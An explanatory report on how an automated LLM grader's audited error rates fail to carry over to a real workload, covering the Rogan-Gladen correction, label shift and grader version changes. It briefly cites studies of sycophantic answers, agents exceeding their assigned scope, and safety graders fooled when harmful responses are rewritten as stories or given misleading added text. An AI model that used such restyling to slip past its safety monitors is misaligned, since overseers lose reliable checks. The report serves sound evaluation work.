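# When an Automated Grader's Error Rates Differ Between the Audit Sample and the Real Workload

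## How an audit measures a grader's errors

An automated grader is a program, usually a large language model (LLM), that marks answers as pass or fail in place of a human. Papers also call it a judge or a verifier. Evaluators use graders to score AI systems on tasks they cannot mark with a simple answer key, such as legal advice or the log of a software agent's work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. It advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

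Evaluators audit automated graders because graders make mistakes. People carefully mark a small sample of answers, and the evaluator counts how often the grader's verdicts differ from theirs. The evaluator then relies on these error rates when the grader marks thousands of other answers that nobody will check. Whether the rates hold for those answers depends on what has changed since the audit.

### An audit of 400 answers

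Suppose a company wants to know how many of a new model's 10,000 answers to science questions are correct. It audited its grader some months ago on 400 answers from an older model. The 400 answers are the audit sample and the 10,000 are the workload. The numbers are invented, but the audit's size is realistic. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) drew 400 trivia questions at random and had people mark nine models' answers.

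Each answer in the audit sample has a grader verdict and a true label, meaning the verdict that the company treats as correct. The audit gave these counts:

| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 285 | 25 | 310 |
| Grader fails | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Sensitivity (q1) is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, here 285 of 300, or 95%. Specificity (q0) is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 75 of 100, or 75%. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus 1, which is 0.70 here. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a J of 0, because its verdict gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

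The same table also gives the grader's accuracy and precision, which evaluators quote more often. Accuracy, also called agreement with humans, is the share of answers on which the grader matches the true label, here 360 of 400, or 90%. Precision is the share of passed answers that should have passed, here 285 of 310, or 92%.

The labels an audit treats as true can themselves be uncertain. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, audited a grader that looks for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Three annotators labelled 299 responses and discussed their disagreements, but still split two to one on 28 of the 297 responses that all three labelled yes or no. The grader matched the majority on 93% of the unanimous cases and 79% of the split ones, so some of what an audit counts as grader error is disagreement among the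 human annotators.

From here on, "positive" means a correct answer. Safety studies usually use it to mean a harmful answer, because that is what they are looking for. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping the classes exchanges sensitivity and specificity and leaves J unchanged, but turns precision into a different quantity. This report therefore describes safety results in words. For example, *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assigned job, reports a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 100% and a precision of 72%. In words, an expert who checked 100 agent runs found no violation that the grader had missed, and 36 of the 50 runs that the grader had flagged were real violations.

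### From the true score to the pass rate

Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 new answers are correct. The true score, θ, is then 30%, but the company doesn't know this. If the grader errs at the rates the audit measured, it passes 95% of the 3,000 correct answers (2,850) and 25% of the 7,000 incorrect ones (1,750), for a total of 4,600. The pass rate, p, is therefore 46%, and if the company published it as the model's score, it would overstate the true score by 16 points.

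The same count works for any numbers. A share θ of the answers is correct, and the grader passes a fraction q1 of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is incorrect, and the grader passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two groups gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Both Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, build on this equation. (Solved for θ, it becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction, which recovers the true score from the pass rate.) Collecting the terms in θ makes it easier to read:

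p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

The first term is the lowest possible pass rate, since this grader would pass 25% of the answers in the workload even if all of them were wrong. J is the slope, so each extra 10 points of true score adds 7 points to the pass rate. When the grader has the same error rates on two models, the difference between their pass rates is J times the difference between their true scores, which is why Collot and colleagues prefer J as a measure of a grader's quality.

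A floor above zero and a slope below one mean that the raw pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. It is exactly right only where wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers cancel, at

θ = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

For the company's grader this comes to 0.25/0.30, or about 83%. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, whose crossing point is 75%. Thakur and colleagues tested a small grader, Gemma 2B, that scored some models above their human-assigned scores and others far below. Fixed error rates could produce this pattern, but so could error rates that differ from model to model, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

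### Why agreement and precision depend on the mix

Agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many answers of each kind there are. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* writes it, in the notation used here, as the medical version of the same sum:

agreement = q0 + (q1 − q0)·θ

If sensitivity is the higher of the two, agreement rises as the share of correct answers rises. If specificity is higher, agreement falls. It stays put only when the two are equal. For the company's grader, with sensitivity held at 95% and specificity at 75%, the figures run as follows:

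| True score | Pass rate | Agreement | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 77% | 30% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 85% | 79% |
| 75% (audit sample) | 77.5% | 90% | 92% |
| 90% | 88% | 93% | 97% |

The grader is equally good in every row, but its agreement with humans falls from 90% on the audit sample to 81% on the new model's answers, of which 30% are correct. Precision falls further, because there are more incorrect answers to pass wrongly and fewer correct ones to pass rightly. This effect has long been known in medical testing. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The share of people testing positive who have the disease is 82% when half of those tested have it, but 19% when 5% do.

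Agreement limits how wrong a score can be, but only for the answers on which it was measured. Each wrong verdict changes the number of passes by at most one, so 90% agreement on a set of answers means that the pass rate for that set is within 10 points of the true score. The error reaches that limit when all the wrong verdicts go in the same direction. This happened in the sycophancy audit, where the grader agreed with the human majority on 92% of responses. All 24 disagreements were acceptable responses that the grader had flagged, so it flagged 51.8% of responses while people flagged 43.8%. Thakur and colleagues report graders with more than 90% agreement whose scores were more than 10 points from the human score. That is impossible for a single set of answers, so the agreement was presumably an average across models and the score was for one model.

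In an audit from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers about Korean fire-safety law, the mix of acceptable and unacceptable answers has the opposite effect. Of every 100 answers, human raters accepted 72, of which the grader passed 61.2 and failed 10.8. They rejected the other 28, of which the grader passed 0.9 and failed 27.1. Agreement was 88.3%, sensitivity 85% and specificity 97%. The grader was strict, and its pass rate of 62% was 10 points below the true 72%. The study also used this grader on several weaker models, some of which had pass rates below 10%. If the grader's error rates stayed the same for a model with a true pass rate of 10%, agreement would rise to about 96% and the grader's pass rate would be 11%, close to the true rate. A reader who saw only the 88% agreement would expect the grader to do no better on the weaker models' answers.

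The mix can also make the worse of two graders look better. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second has higher agreement (90% to 85%) because most of the sample is harmless, but the first has higher J (0.61 to 0.49). With equal numbers of violations and harmless responses, the first would also have higher agreement, by about 81% to 75%. A program that never flagged anything would have had 91.7% agreement on the original sample, higher than either grader.

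### Three things that can change

The share of correct answers can change between an audit and the real workload. The answers can also be of a different kind, which can change the grader's error rates, or someone can change the grader.

So far only the share of correct answers has changed, which happens whenever the new model is better or worse than the audited one. This is the mildest of the three changes because the pass-rate equation already accounts for it. The audit's figures for agreement and precision become outdated, but those for sensitivity and specificity remain usable.

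The error rates measured in an audit remain usable only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the real workload. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating a test's sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but notes in passing that they can change with the population tested. This variation is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed sensitivity or specificity varying with how common the disease was. It also describes an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result was 17 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it among patients with normal or low blood pressure, but 3.8 times as likely among patients with high blood pressure.

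The pass-rate equation reveals the same effect in the sycophancy study. In the audit, the grader wrongly flagged 24 of 168 acceptable responses, or 14%. At that rate, it should flag at least 14% of any model's responses, even if the model never misbehaves. But in the main experiment, on questions without added context, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report flag rates of 0.3% or less for Claude 4.6 Opus. Chance cannot explain the gap, since a 95% interval around the audited rate runs from about 10% to 20%. If the same grader produced both figures, it wrongly flagged far fewer of that model's responses than the audit would predict, and applying the audited rate there would give a negative estimate for the share of sycophantic responses. One plausible reason is that the audit contained more borderline cases, where the grader's errors were concentrated, and that responses are easier to grade when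 a model plainly corrects the user.

Finally, the grader can change while the answers stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of specially built test proposals, but on the ordinary ones the difference was too small to tell from zero. The new Mistral gave 93% of the ordinary proposals an identical score, and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. These graders give scores on a scale, but if an evaluator uses a fixed cut-off to turn such scores into passes, a shift in the scores also changes sensitivity and specificity.

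A newer version of a model is not reliably a better grader. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models at judging search results and found steady gains in some model families and ups and downs in others. Even if the model stays the same, rewording a grader's prompt merely to make it clearer can shift its verdicts, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which advises storing the grader's version with every human-checked sample.

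These changes are hard to tell apart from the pass rate alone. Suppose the company's pass rate falls from 46% to 40% next month. If the audited error rates still apply, the true score has dropped from 30% to about 21%. But the true score could still be 30% if specificity on the new answers has risen from 75% to about 84%. An unannounced update to the grader could cause that rise without any change in the answers. The equation has one observed number, p, and three unknowns, so the company needs either fresh true labels or a good reason to believe that the old error rates still apply.

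## What must stay the same for audited error rates to carry over

An evaluator who has good reason to trust the old error rates can use them to calculate the true score from the pass rate. The arithmetic is short, but justifying the assumption that those rates still apply is harder. That assumption depends on the answers being graded as much as on the grader.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The correction is named after Rogan and Gladen. Their 1978 paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of a population that tests positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share that is ill, and gave the adjustment.

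For a grader, the adjustment follows from the pass-rate equation in two steps:

p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

p + q0 − 1 = J·θ

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The subtraction removes the floor under the pass rate, and dividing by J corrects for the slope below one. In the company's case, the pass rate of 46% gives (0.46 + 0.75 − 1)/0.70 = 0.21/0.70, or 30%, which is the true score. The division also magnifies errors, so with a J of 0.70, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the corrected score.

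Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a medical case. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. A separate validation study of a rapid test common in the region had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and with those rates the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. That specificity rested on 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none of them had, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be below zero. (The standard error that Edwards and colleagues report, 3.7 points, is larger than the estimate itself.)

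The formula has no answer when J is 0, because the pass rate is then the same whatever the true score. When J is not 0, a grader with fixed error rates can only produce pass rates between 1 − q0, when every answer is wrong, and q1, when every answer is right. For the company's grader that range is 25% to 95%. A pass rate outside the range, as with the sycophancy grader described earlier, gives an impossible true score, below 0% or above 100%. Edwards and colleagues list two explanations: the error rates were wrong to begin with, or they do not apply to the new population. A small sample can also produce such a pass rate by chance.

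This check only works in one direction. A pass rate of 46% gives a sensible-looking 30% whether or not the audited rates still hold.

### More than two categories

Many graders choose between several verdicts, such as correct, partly correct and incorrect. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the same idea to any number of categories. The paper calls the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only a classifier's outputs. The paper's motivating example is a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January the detector reports pneumonia in 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the real rate.

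In place of two error rates, the method uses a confusion matrix, which records how often each true category receives each verdict. Here is an invented one for a grader with three verdicts:

| | Truly correct | Truly partly correct | Truly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader says correct | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Grader says partly correct | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Grader says incorrect | 0% | 10% | 70% |

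Suppose that on a new workload the grader marks 40% of answers correct, 29% partly correct and 31% incorrect. Call the unknown true shares a, b and c. Each row of the matrix then gives one equation:

0.9a + 0.3b + 0.1c = 0.40

0.1a + 0.6b + 0.2c = 0.29

0.0a + 0.1b + 0.7c = 0.31

The only solution is a = 30%, b = 30% and c = 40%, so the grader had reported too many correct answers and too few incorrect ones. Solving the equations means multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the verdict shares. With two categories, the matrix contains only q1, q0 and their complements, and its determinant is J. Lee and colleagues show that inverting this matrix gives the Rogan-Gladen formula.

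Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated shares approach the true ones as the samples grow, under these conditions:

- Answers in each true category have the same make-up in the audit and the workload.
- Every category that occurs in the workload also occurs in the audit.
- The matrix is invertible. This fails if, for example, the grader treats partly correct and incorrect answers identically, since no count of verdicts could then separate them.

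An evaluator can check the last condition from the audit alone. If the condition fails, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the categories the grader cannot tell apart, or using the grader's probabilities for each category instead of its final verdicts.

A matrix that can only just be inverted is also a problem, because inverting it turns small sampling errors into large ones. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, calls the result brittle when an evaluator estimates each column from at most a few hundred examples, especially for rare categories. A simulation by Lee and colleagues illustrates this. They simulated 1,000 conference papers in six categories from strong reject to strong accept, with a grader that favoured the middle of the scale, and audited it on 200 more. For the 250 papers that deserved a weak accept, the raw count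 averaged 312 and the corrected count 265. For the 300 that deserved a weak reject, the raw count averaged 322 and the corrected count 280, so the correction replaced an overcount of 22 with an undercount of 20. The corrected counts for these two categories also varied between runs three to five times as much as the raw ones.

### Label shift and covariate shift

The first of those conditions defines label shift, in which the proportions of correct and incorrect answers change but the make-up of each group stays the same. If x is an answer and y is its true label, P(x | y) is the same in the audit and the workload, and only P(y) differs. In covariate shift, by contrast, the mix of answers P(x) changes, but the chance that a given kind of answer is correct, P(y | x), stays the same.

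Lipton and colleagues use pneumonia to illustrate the difference between label shift and covariate shift. In an outbreak, more people have pneumonia but the disease causes the same symptoms, so this is label shift. A cough is then stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was before the outbreak. This could not happen under covariate shift, which assumes that the probability of pneumonia given a cough stays the same.

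For graded answers, label shift describes a new model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the old one, but more or fewer of them. Covariate shift describes one model answering a different mix of questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of recall questions and 50% of calculations right. The grader passes 95% of correct answers of both kinds, but it fails 90% of wrong recall answers and only 60% of wrong calculations. In an audit with equal numbers of each question type, 70% of answers are correct and the grader's specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails, is 65%. If the workload has nine calculations for every recall question, 54% of answers are correct and specificity falls to 61%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the audit's rates, then estimates that 57% of answers are correct, which is 3 points too high.

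In this case the evaluator can easily fix the problem, because anyone can see which questions are calculations. Weighting the audit's human labels by the new mix gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. More generally, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate, and then combining the results. Edwards and colleagues give the same advice for patient groups.

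A new model answering new questions may fit neither description. Lipton and colleagues note that neither kind of shift holds when an unobserved factor influences both the label and the features. A model's ability is such a factor, since it affects both how many answers are right and what the wrong ones look like.

Label shift is enough for the audited rates to carry over. A fixed grader's verdict depends only on the answer, so if the incorrect answers in the workload are of the same kinds and in the same proportions as those in the audit, the grader will fail the same share of them. The rates can also carry over without label shift. For example, if a new model uses British spelling and spelling doesn't affect the grader's verdicts, the error rates stay the same even though the answers have changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore requires only that the average sensitivity and average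 specificity be the same as in the audit, which is a weaker condition than label shift.

The evaluator can partly test for label shift without new human labels. Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the audited answers so that each category has its estimated share in the workload, then comparing their features with those of the workload's answers. If label shift holds, the two sets should match apart from sampling noise. The test is useful only if the evaluator picks features related to the grader's mistakes. Comparing lengths would not detect that errors in the answers had become subtler, and comparing writing styles might show a large difference that doesn't affect the verdicts.

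### What each estimate takes from the audit

Rogan-Gladen is one of several ways to combine an audit with a pass rate, and each needs a different quantity to stay the same between the audit sample and the real workload. An evaluator who reports the raw pass rate doesn't use the audit at all, so the result is accurate only if false passes and false failures cancel out.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the grader's average error. In its basic form, which Chen and colleagues set out for LLM graders, the evaluator finds how far the pass rate exceeds the true score in the audit and takes that amount off the workload's pass rate:

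θ = p − (p_audit − θ_audit)

For this to work, the gap between pass rate and true score must be the same in both places.

A third option is to correct by precision. The evaluator measures what share of passed answers and what share of failed answers were truly correct in the audit, then applies those shares to the workload's verdicts. Both shares must be the same in the workload as in the audit.

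In the company's audit, 75% of answers were correct and 77.5% passed, so the gap was 2.5 points. Of the 310 passed answers 91.9% were correct, and of the 90 failed ones 16.7% were. Applied to the new model, whose true score is 30%, the methods give:

| Estimate | Must be equal in audit and workload | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Nothing (but the two kinds of error must cancel in the workload) | 46% |
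| Basic PPI | Pass rate minus true score | 43.5% |
| Correction by precision | Share correct among passed answers, and among failed answers | 51% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 30% |

The correction by precision is worse than no correction. It treats 92% of the new model's passes as deserved, when the real figure is 62%, because the audit was full of correct answers and the workload is not. PPI removes only 2.5 of the 16 excess points, for a similar reason. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the error of PPI is

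(1 − J)(θ_audit − θ)

which here is 0.30 × 0.45, or 13.5 points. A good grader makes the error small, and it disappears if the two true scores are equal.

The company's trouble comes from using PPI with an audit of a different model, not from PPI itself. Chen and colleagues analyse the case where people label a random sample of answers from a single population. All the quantities in the table then match on average, and basic PPI is unbiased at any sample size. In large samples, both basic PPI and PPI++, a version that adjusts how much weight the grader's verdicts get, are more precise than Rogan-Gladen.

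Lee and colleagues simulated this situation. Their grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The workload has 1,000 answers, of which 50% are correct on average, and the audit has 200, of which the share correct ranges from 25% to 75%. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and found that Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI and the correction by precision were biased whenever the audit's true score differed from the workload's. Putting their settings into the formulas gives the size of the effect:

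| True score in the audit | Raw pass rate | Audit's human labels alone | Basic PPI | Correction by precision | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 25% | 40% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 66% | 50% |

This is a strong result for Rogan-Gladen, but it depends on the simulation's assumption that the grader has the same two error rates in the audit and the workload. Only the share of correct answers changes. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same grader and prompt for both sets, but that doesn't ensure that the answers are similar. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the grader differently in the two sets. Their experiment on real data doesn't test the assumption either, because they split one collection of human-labelled comparisons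 at random into an audit and a workload. The abstract's claim that the method "remains unbiased under distribution shift" therefore holds when only the share of correct answers shifts, but not for shifts in general.

### How error rates change when no verdict does

A grader's specificity is an average over all the kinds of wrong answer it meets. Suppose there are two kinds. Easy errors, such as a wrong final number, get caught 95% of the time. Subtle errors, such as a valid-looking argument with one false step, get caught 40% of the time. In the audit, 80% of the wrong answers contain easy errors, so specificity is

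0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

The new model makes fewer blunders, and only 30% of its wrong answers are of the easy kind. Specificity on the workload is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

The grader is the same program with the same prompt, and it would give each answer the same verdict as before. Its specificity has still dropped by more than 27 points because the mix of incorrect answers has changed.

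To see what this does to a corrected score, take the workload's real pass rate, which depends on the workload's error rates, and put it into a formula that contains the audit's:

p = (1 − q0_workload) + θ·J_workload

estimate = (p + q0_audit − 1) / J_audit = (θ·J_workload + q0_audit − q0_workload) / J_audit

Let the true score be 60% and the sensitivity 90% in both sets. J is then 0.74 in the audit and 0.465 in the workload. The grader passes 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of the answers rightly and 0.40 × 0.435 = 17.4% wrongly, so the pass rate is 71.4%. The "corrected" score is

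(0.60 × 0.465 + 0.84 − 0.565) / 0.74 = 0.554 / 0.74 = 74.9%

The raw pass rate was 11.4 points too high, and the correction has made it 14.9 points too high.

The correction moved the score in the wrong direction because it used the audit's error rates. Under those rates, the grader's crossing point, the pass rate at which its two kinds of error cancel, is about 62%. A pass rate of 71.4% is above that, which implies that the grader was too harsh, so the formula raises the score. Under the workload's error rates, the crossing point is 81%, so the grader was too lenient at this pass rate and the formula should have lowered the score.

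Subtracting θ from the estimate and collecting terms gives the error for any change in the two rates:

error = [(1 − θ)(q0_audit − q0_workload) + θ(q1_workload − q1_audit)] / J_audit

The error from a change in specificity is proportional to the share of incorrect answers, and the error from a change in sensitivity is proportional to the share of correct ones. A drop in specificity therefore distorts the scores of weak models most. If the new model's true score were 20%, the corrected score would be about 50% and the raw pass rate 53%, so correcting would still help slightly. In this example, correcting with the old rates gives a less accurate score than the raw pass rate when the true score is between about 39% and 89%, and a more accurate one outside that range.

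An easier workload causes the opposite error, making the corrected score too low. If 95% of the wrong answers had easy errors, specificity would be 92%. The 60% model would then have a raw pass rate of 57.1% and a corrected score of 55.5%, so the raw score would again be closer to the truth.

Measuring each group separately solved the problem with recall questions and calculations, but it doesn't help here. The evaluator would have to know which answers in the workload contain subtle errors, which requires first finding out which answers are wrong. Separate rates help only if something visible, such as subject or length, correlates with how subtle the errors are. The pass rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, since 71.4% is well within the 16% to 90% range that the audited rates allow.

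### Evidence from medical tests

The diagnostic tests for which Rogan and Gladen devised their correction have the same problem. In 1978, the year of that correction, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study can make a diagnostic test look better than it is if the sick and healthy people in it cover too narrow a range. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infections, both of which disappointed after early optimism. They also warned that results can be too high if the people who establish the true diagnosis do not work independently of the test. The equivalent in an audit would be annotators who see the grader's verdict before they give their own.

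*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains why a test's error rates depend on who is tested. Many diseases are a matter of degree and are defined by a cut-off, as diabetes is by blood sugar. A test that measures the underlying quantity with some error rarely misclassifies people far from the cut-off and often misclassifies people near it. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many of the ill and how many of the healthy are near the cut-off. When the paper's simulation shifted a whole population along the scale, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points, although the test's measurement error stayed the same. In a population where 20% were ill, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95% when people were spread evenly around a single average. When the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated clusters, sensitivity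 was 98% and specificity was 99%.

An audit made up of model solutions and obvious failures resembles the two clusters. The paper gives a hypothetical medical example, a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another study, in the general population, finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have an infection, the first study's figures imply that 78% of those who test positive are infected, and the second study's imply 50%.

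Correcting a score with outdated error rates can still improve it, as the same numbers show. If the second study is right about the doctor's patients, 14.4% of them will test positive. Correcting that with the first study's rates gives 12.1%, which is closer to the true 10%. The first study's sensitivity and specificity were both too high for these patients, and the resulting errors partly cancel. In the easy-and-subtle example only specificity changed, so nothing offset the resulting error.

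*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the largest survey of real tests. It covers 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 552 meta-analyses and compares studies of the same test at different levels of disease prevalence. From the lowest quarter of prevalence to the highest, the odds that a test would detect a sick person rose by 47%, and the odds that it would clear a healthy one fell by 53%. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the highest. Earlier, smaller studies had also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no clear pattern for sensitivity.

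The share of sick people cannot itself change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from the sick and specificity only from the healthy. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for disease severity and for how patients reach a clinic. They also mention other explanations, such as errors in the reference diagnosis. Their data could not show which explanation was right, partly because only 14 of the 92 reviews behind the meta-analyses had discussed differences in the range of patients. The textbook advice to treat the two rates as stable is therefore a simplification that medical data do not support well.

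If graders follow the medical pattern, the two terms in the error formula add up instead of cancelling. A workload with fewer correct answers than the audit would have higher specificity and lower sensitivity, and both changes would make the corrected score too low. With more correct answers than the audit, both changes would reverse and the corrected score would be too high. Suppose the company's grader shifted as much as medical tests do between the highest and lowest quarters of prevalence. On the new model's answers, its specificity would be about 86% instead of 75%, and its sensitivity about 93% instead of 95%. With a true score of 30%, the pass rate would be 37%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the audited rates would turn that into 18%.

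Murad and colleagues advise doctors that if a condition is much more or less common than it was in the accuracy study, the patients are probably different in other ways, and the published sensitivity and specificity become uncertain. This advice applies to evaluators too, though graders' error rates may not shift by the same amounts as those of blood tests. In theory, the Rogan-Gladen correction can handle any gap between the audit's true score and the workload's, but a wide gap, like the one between the company's 75% and 30%, is a reason to doubt the error rates it uses.

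## Changes of subject and writing style

The evaluator can see an answer's subject, language, length, format and source before anyone marks it, unlike the subtlety of its errors. The evaluator can therefore compare the audit sample with the workload on each of these features and check whether graders' error rates are known to change with those that differ.

### Comparing the audit with the workload

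The simplest check is to compare each group's share of the audit with its share of the workload, where a group might be a subject or a language. It also helps to count the correct and incorrect audited answers in each group separately. Suppose chemistry calculations made up 5% of the company's 400 audited answers but make up 40% of its workload. The audit then contained 20 of them, of which perhaps 5 were wrong. Those 5 answers are the only direct evidence of how often the grader catches a wrong chemistry calculation.

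Counting reveals differences only in features the evaluator thought to count. A text classifier trained to tell audit items from workload items can reveal others. If it does no better than chance on held-out texts, it has found no reliable difference between the two sets. If it does somewhat better, the evaluator can give more weight to the audited items that most resemble the workload.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tried this with LLM graders on eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, summaries and computer code. The classifier separated one task's questions from another's almost perfectly, so there was no overlap for the weights to use, and the weighted and unweighted results were the same. (They trained it on about 40 questions without cross-fitting, and a classifier that counts words can separate almost any two sets that small. But a mathematics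 problem and a summary really do look different.)

A close match on visible features doesn't guarantee that the error rates match. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for graders that report a probability. Suppose every item in a new workload looks the same and gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. The evaluator sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate of the share correct is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Only labels from the workload, or evidence about how a particular change affects graders, can rule out either case.

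### Writing style

The cleanest evidence comes from changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did this with the style of AI responses, using four open safety graders (HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma, LLaMA Guard 3 and WildGuard). It took 100 responses, half harmful and half harmless, from a public set that three people had labelled. Another language model rewrote each response as bullet points, as news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the keywords. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the original ones for 100% of the bullet points, 99% of the news and 100% of the stories.

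The graders were less consistent. This is the share of the 50 harmful responses that each one called safe:

| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

HarmBench's missed-harm rate tripled on stories, rising by 0.24. Bullet points raised each grader's accuracy over all 100 responses by one or two points.

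With only 50 harmful responses, each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, and the confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for HarmBench's miss rate is about 6% to 24% on the original text and 24% to 50% on stories. HarmBench missed 12 more responses when they were rewritten as stories. Because both versions contain the same responses, a paired test can be used, and it gives a probability of about 2% or less for a difference that large arising by chance, whichever responses changed verdict. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six could be due to chance, and so could the gains on bullet points.

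HarmBench also flagged fewer harmless responses when they were stories, 14% instead of 22%. Together the two changes can ruin a corrected score. Suppose a workload consists of stories, of which 20% are harmful. The grader flags 64% of the harmful ones and 14% of the harmless ones, which is 24% of the total. Correcting this with the error rates from the original text gives

(0.24 − 0.22) / (0.88 − 0.22) = 3%

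The raw figure was 4 points too high, and the corrected one is 17 points too low.

Eiras and colleagues also added text meant to mislead the graders, and some graders then missed every harmful response.

Testing a few writing styles may be enough, even though nobody can test them all. *VoirDire* (2026) adjusts graders' scores to make them less sensitive to attractive formatting and to signs of authority, such as a quoted expert. Adjustments based on other kinds of formatting (numbered sections, panels and icons) kept 72% to 81% of the benefit of an adjustment based on the formatting under test. They also kept at least 91% of the benefit on text rewritten to add signs of authority, so graders may react similarly to quite different kinds of presentation.

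### Confidence scores

Some graders report a probability along with each verdict. A grader is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct, and likewise at other levels. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in nine guard models, which are graders that screen prompts or responses for harm. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14%, but its error was 4% on one dataset and 34% on another. Error also varied with the model that wrote the responses. In a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 10.5%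 on responses from Llama 2 and 49% on responses from Solar.

These figures are weaker evidence about error rates than they look. Calibration, like precision, depends on the share of harmful items, which varies between these datasets (SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts). A grader can also be badly calibrated and still give good verdicts. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 35%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93%.

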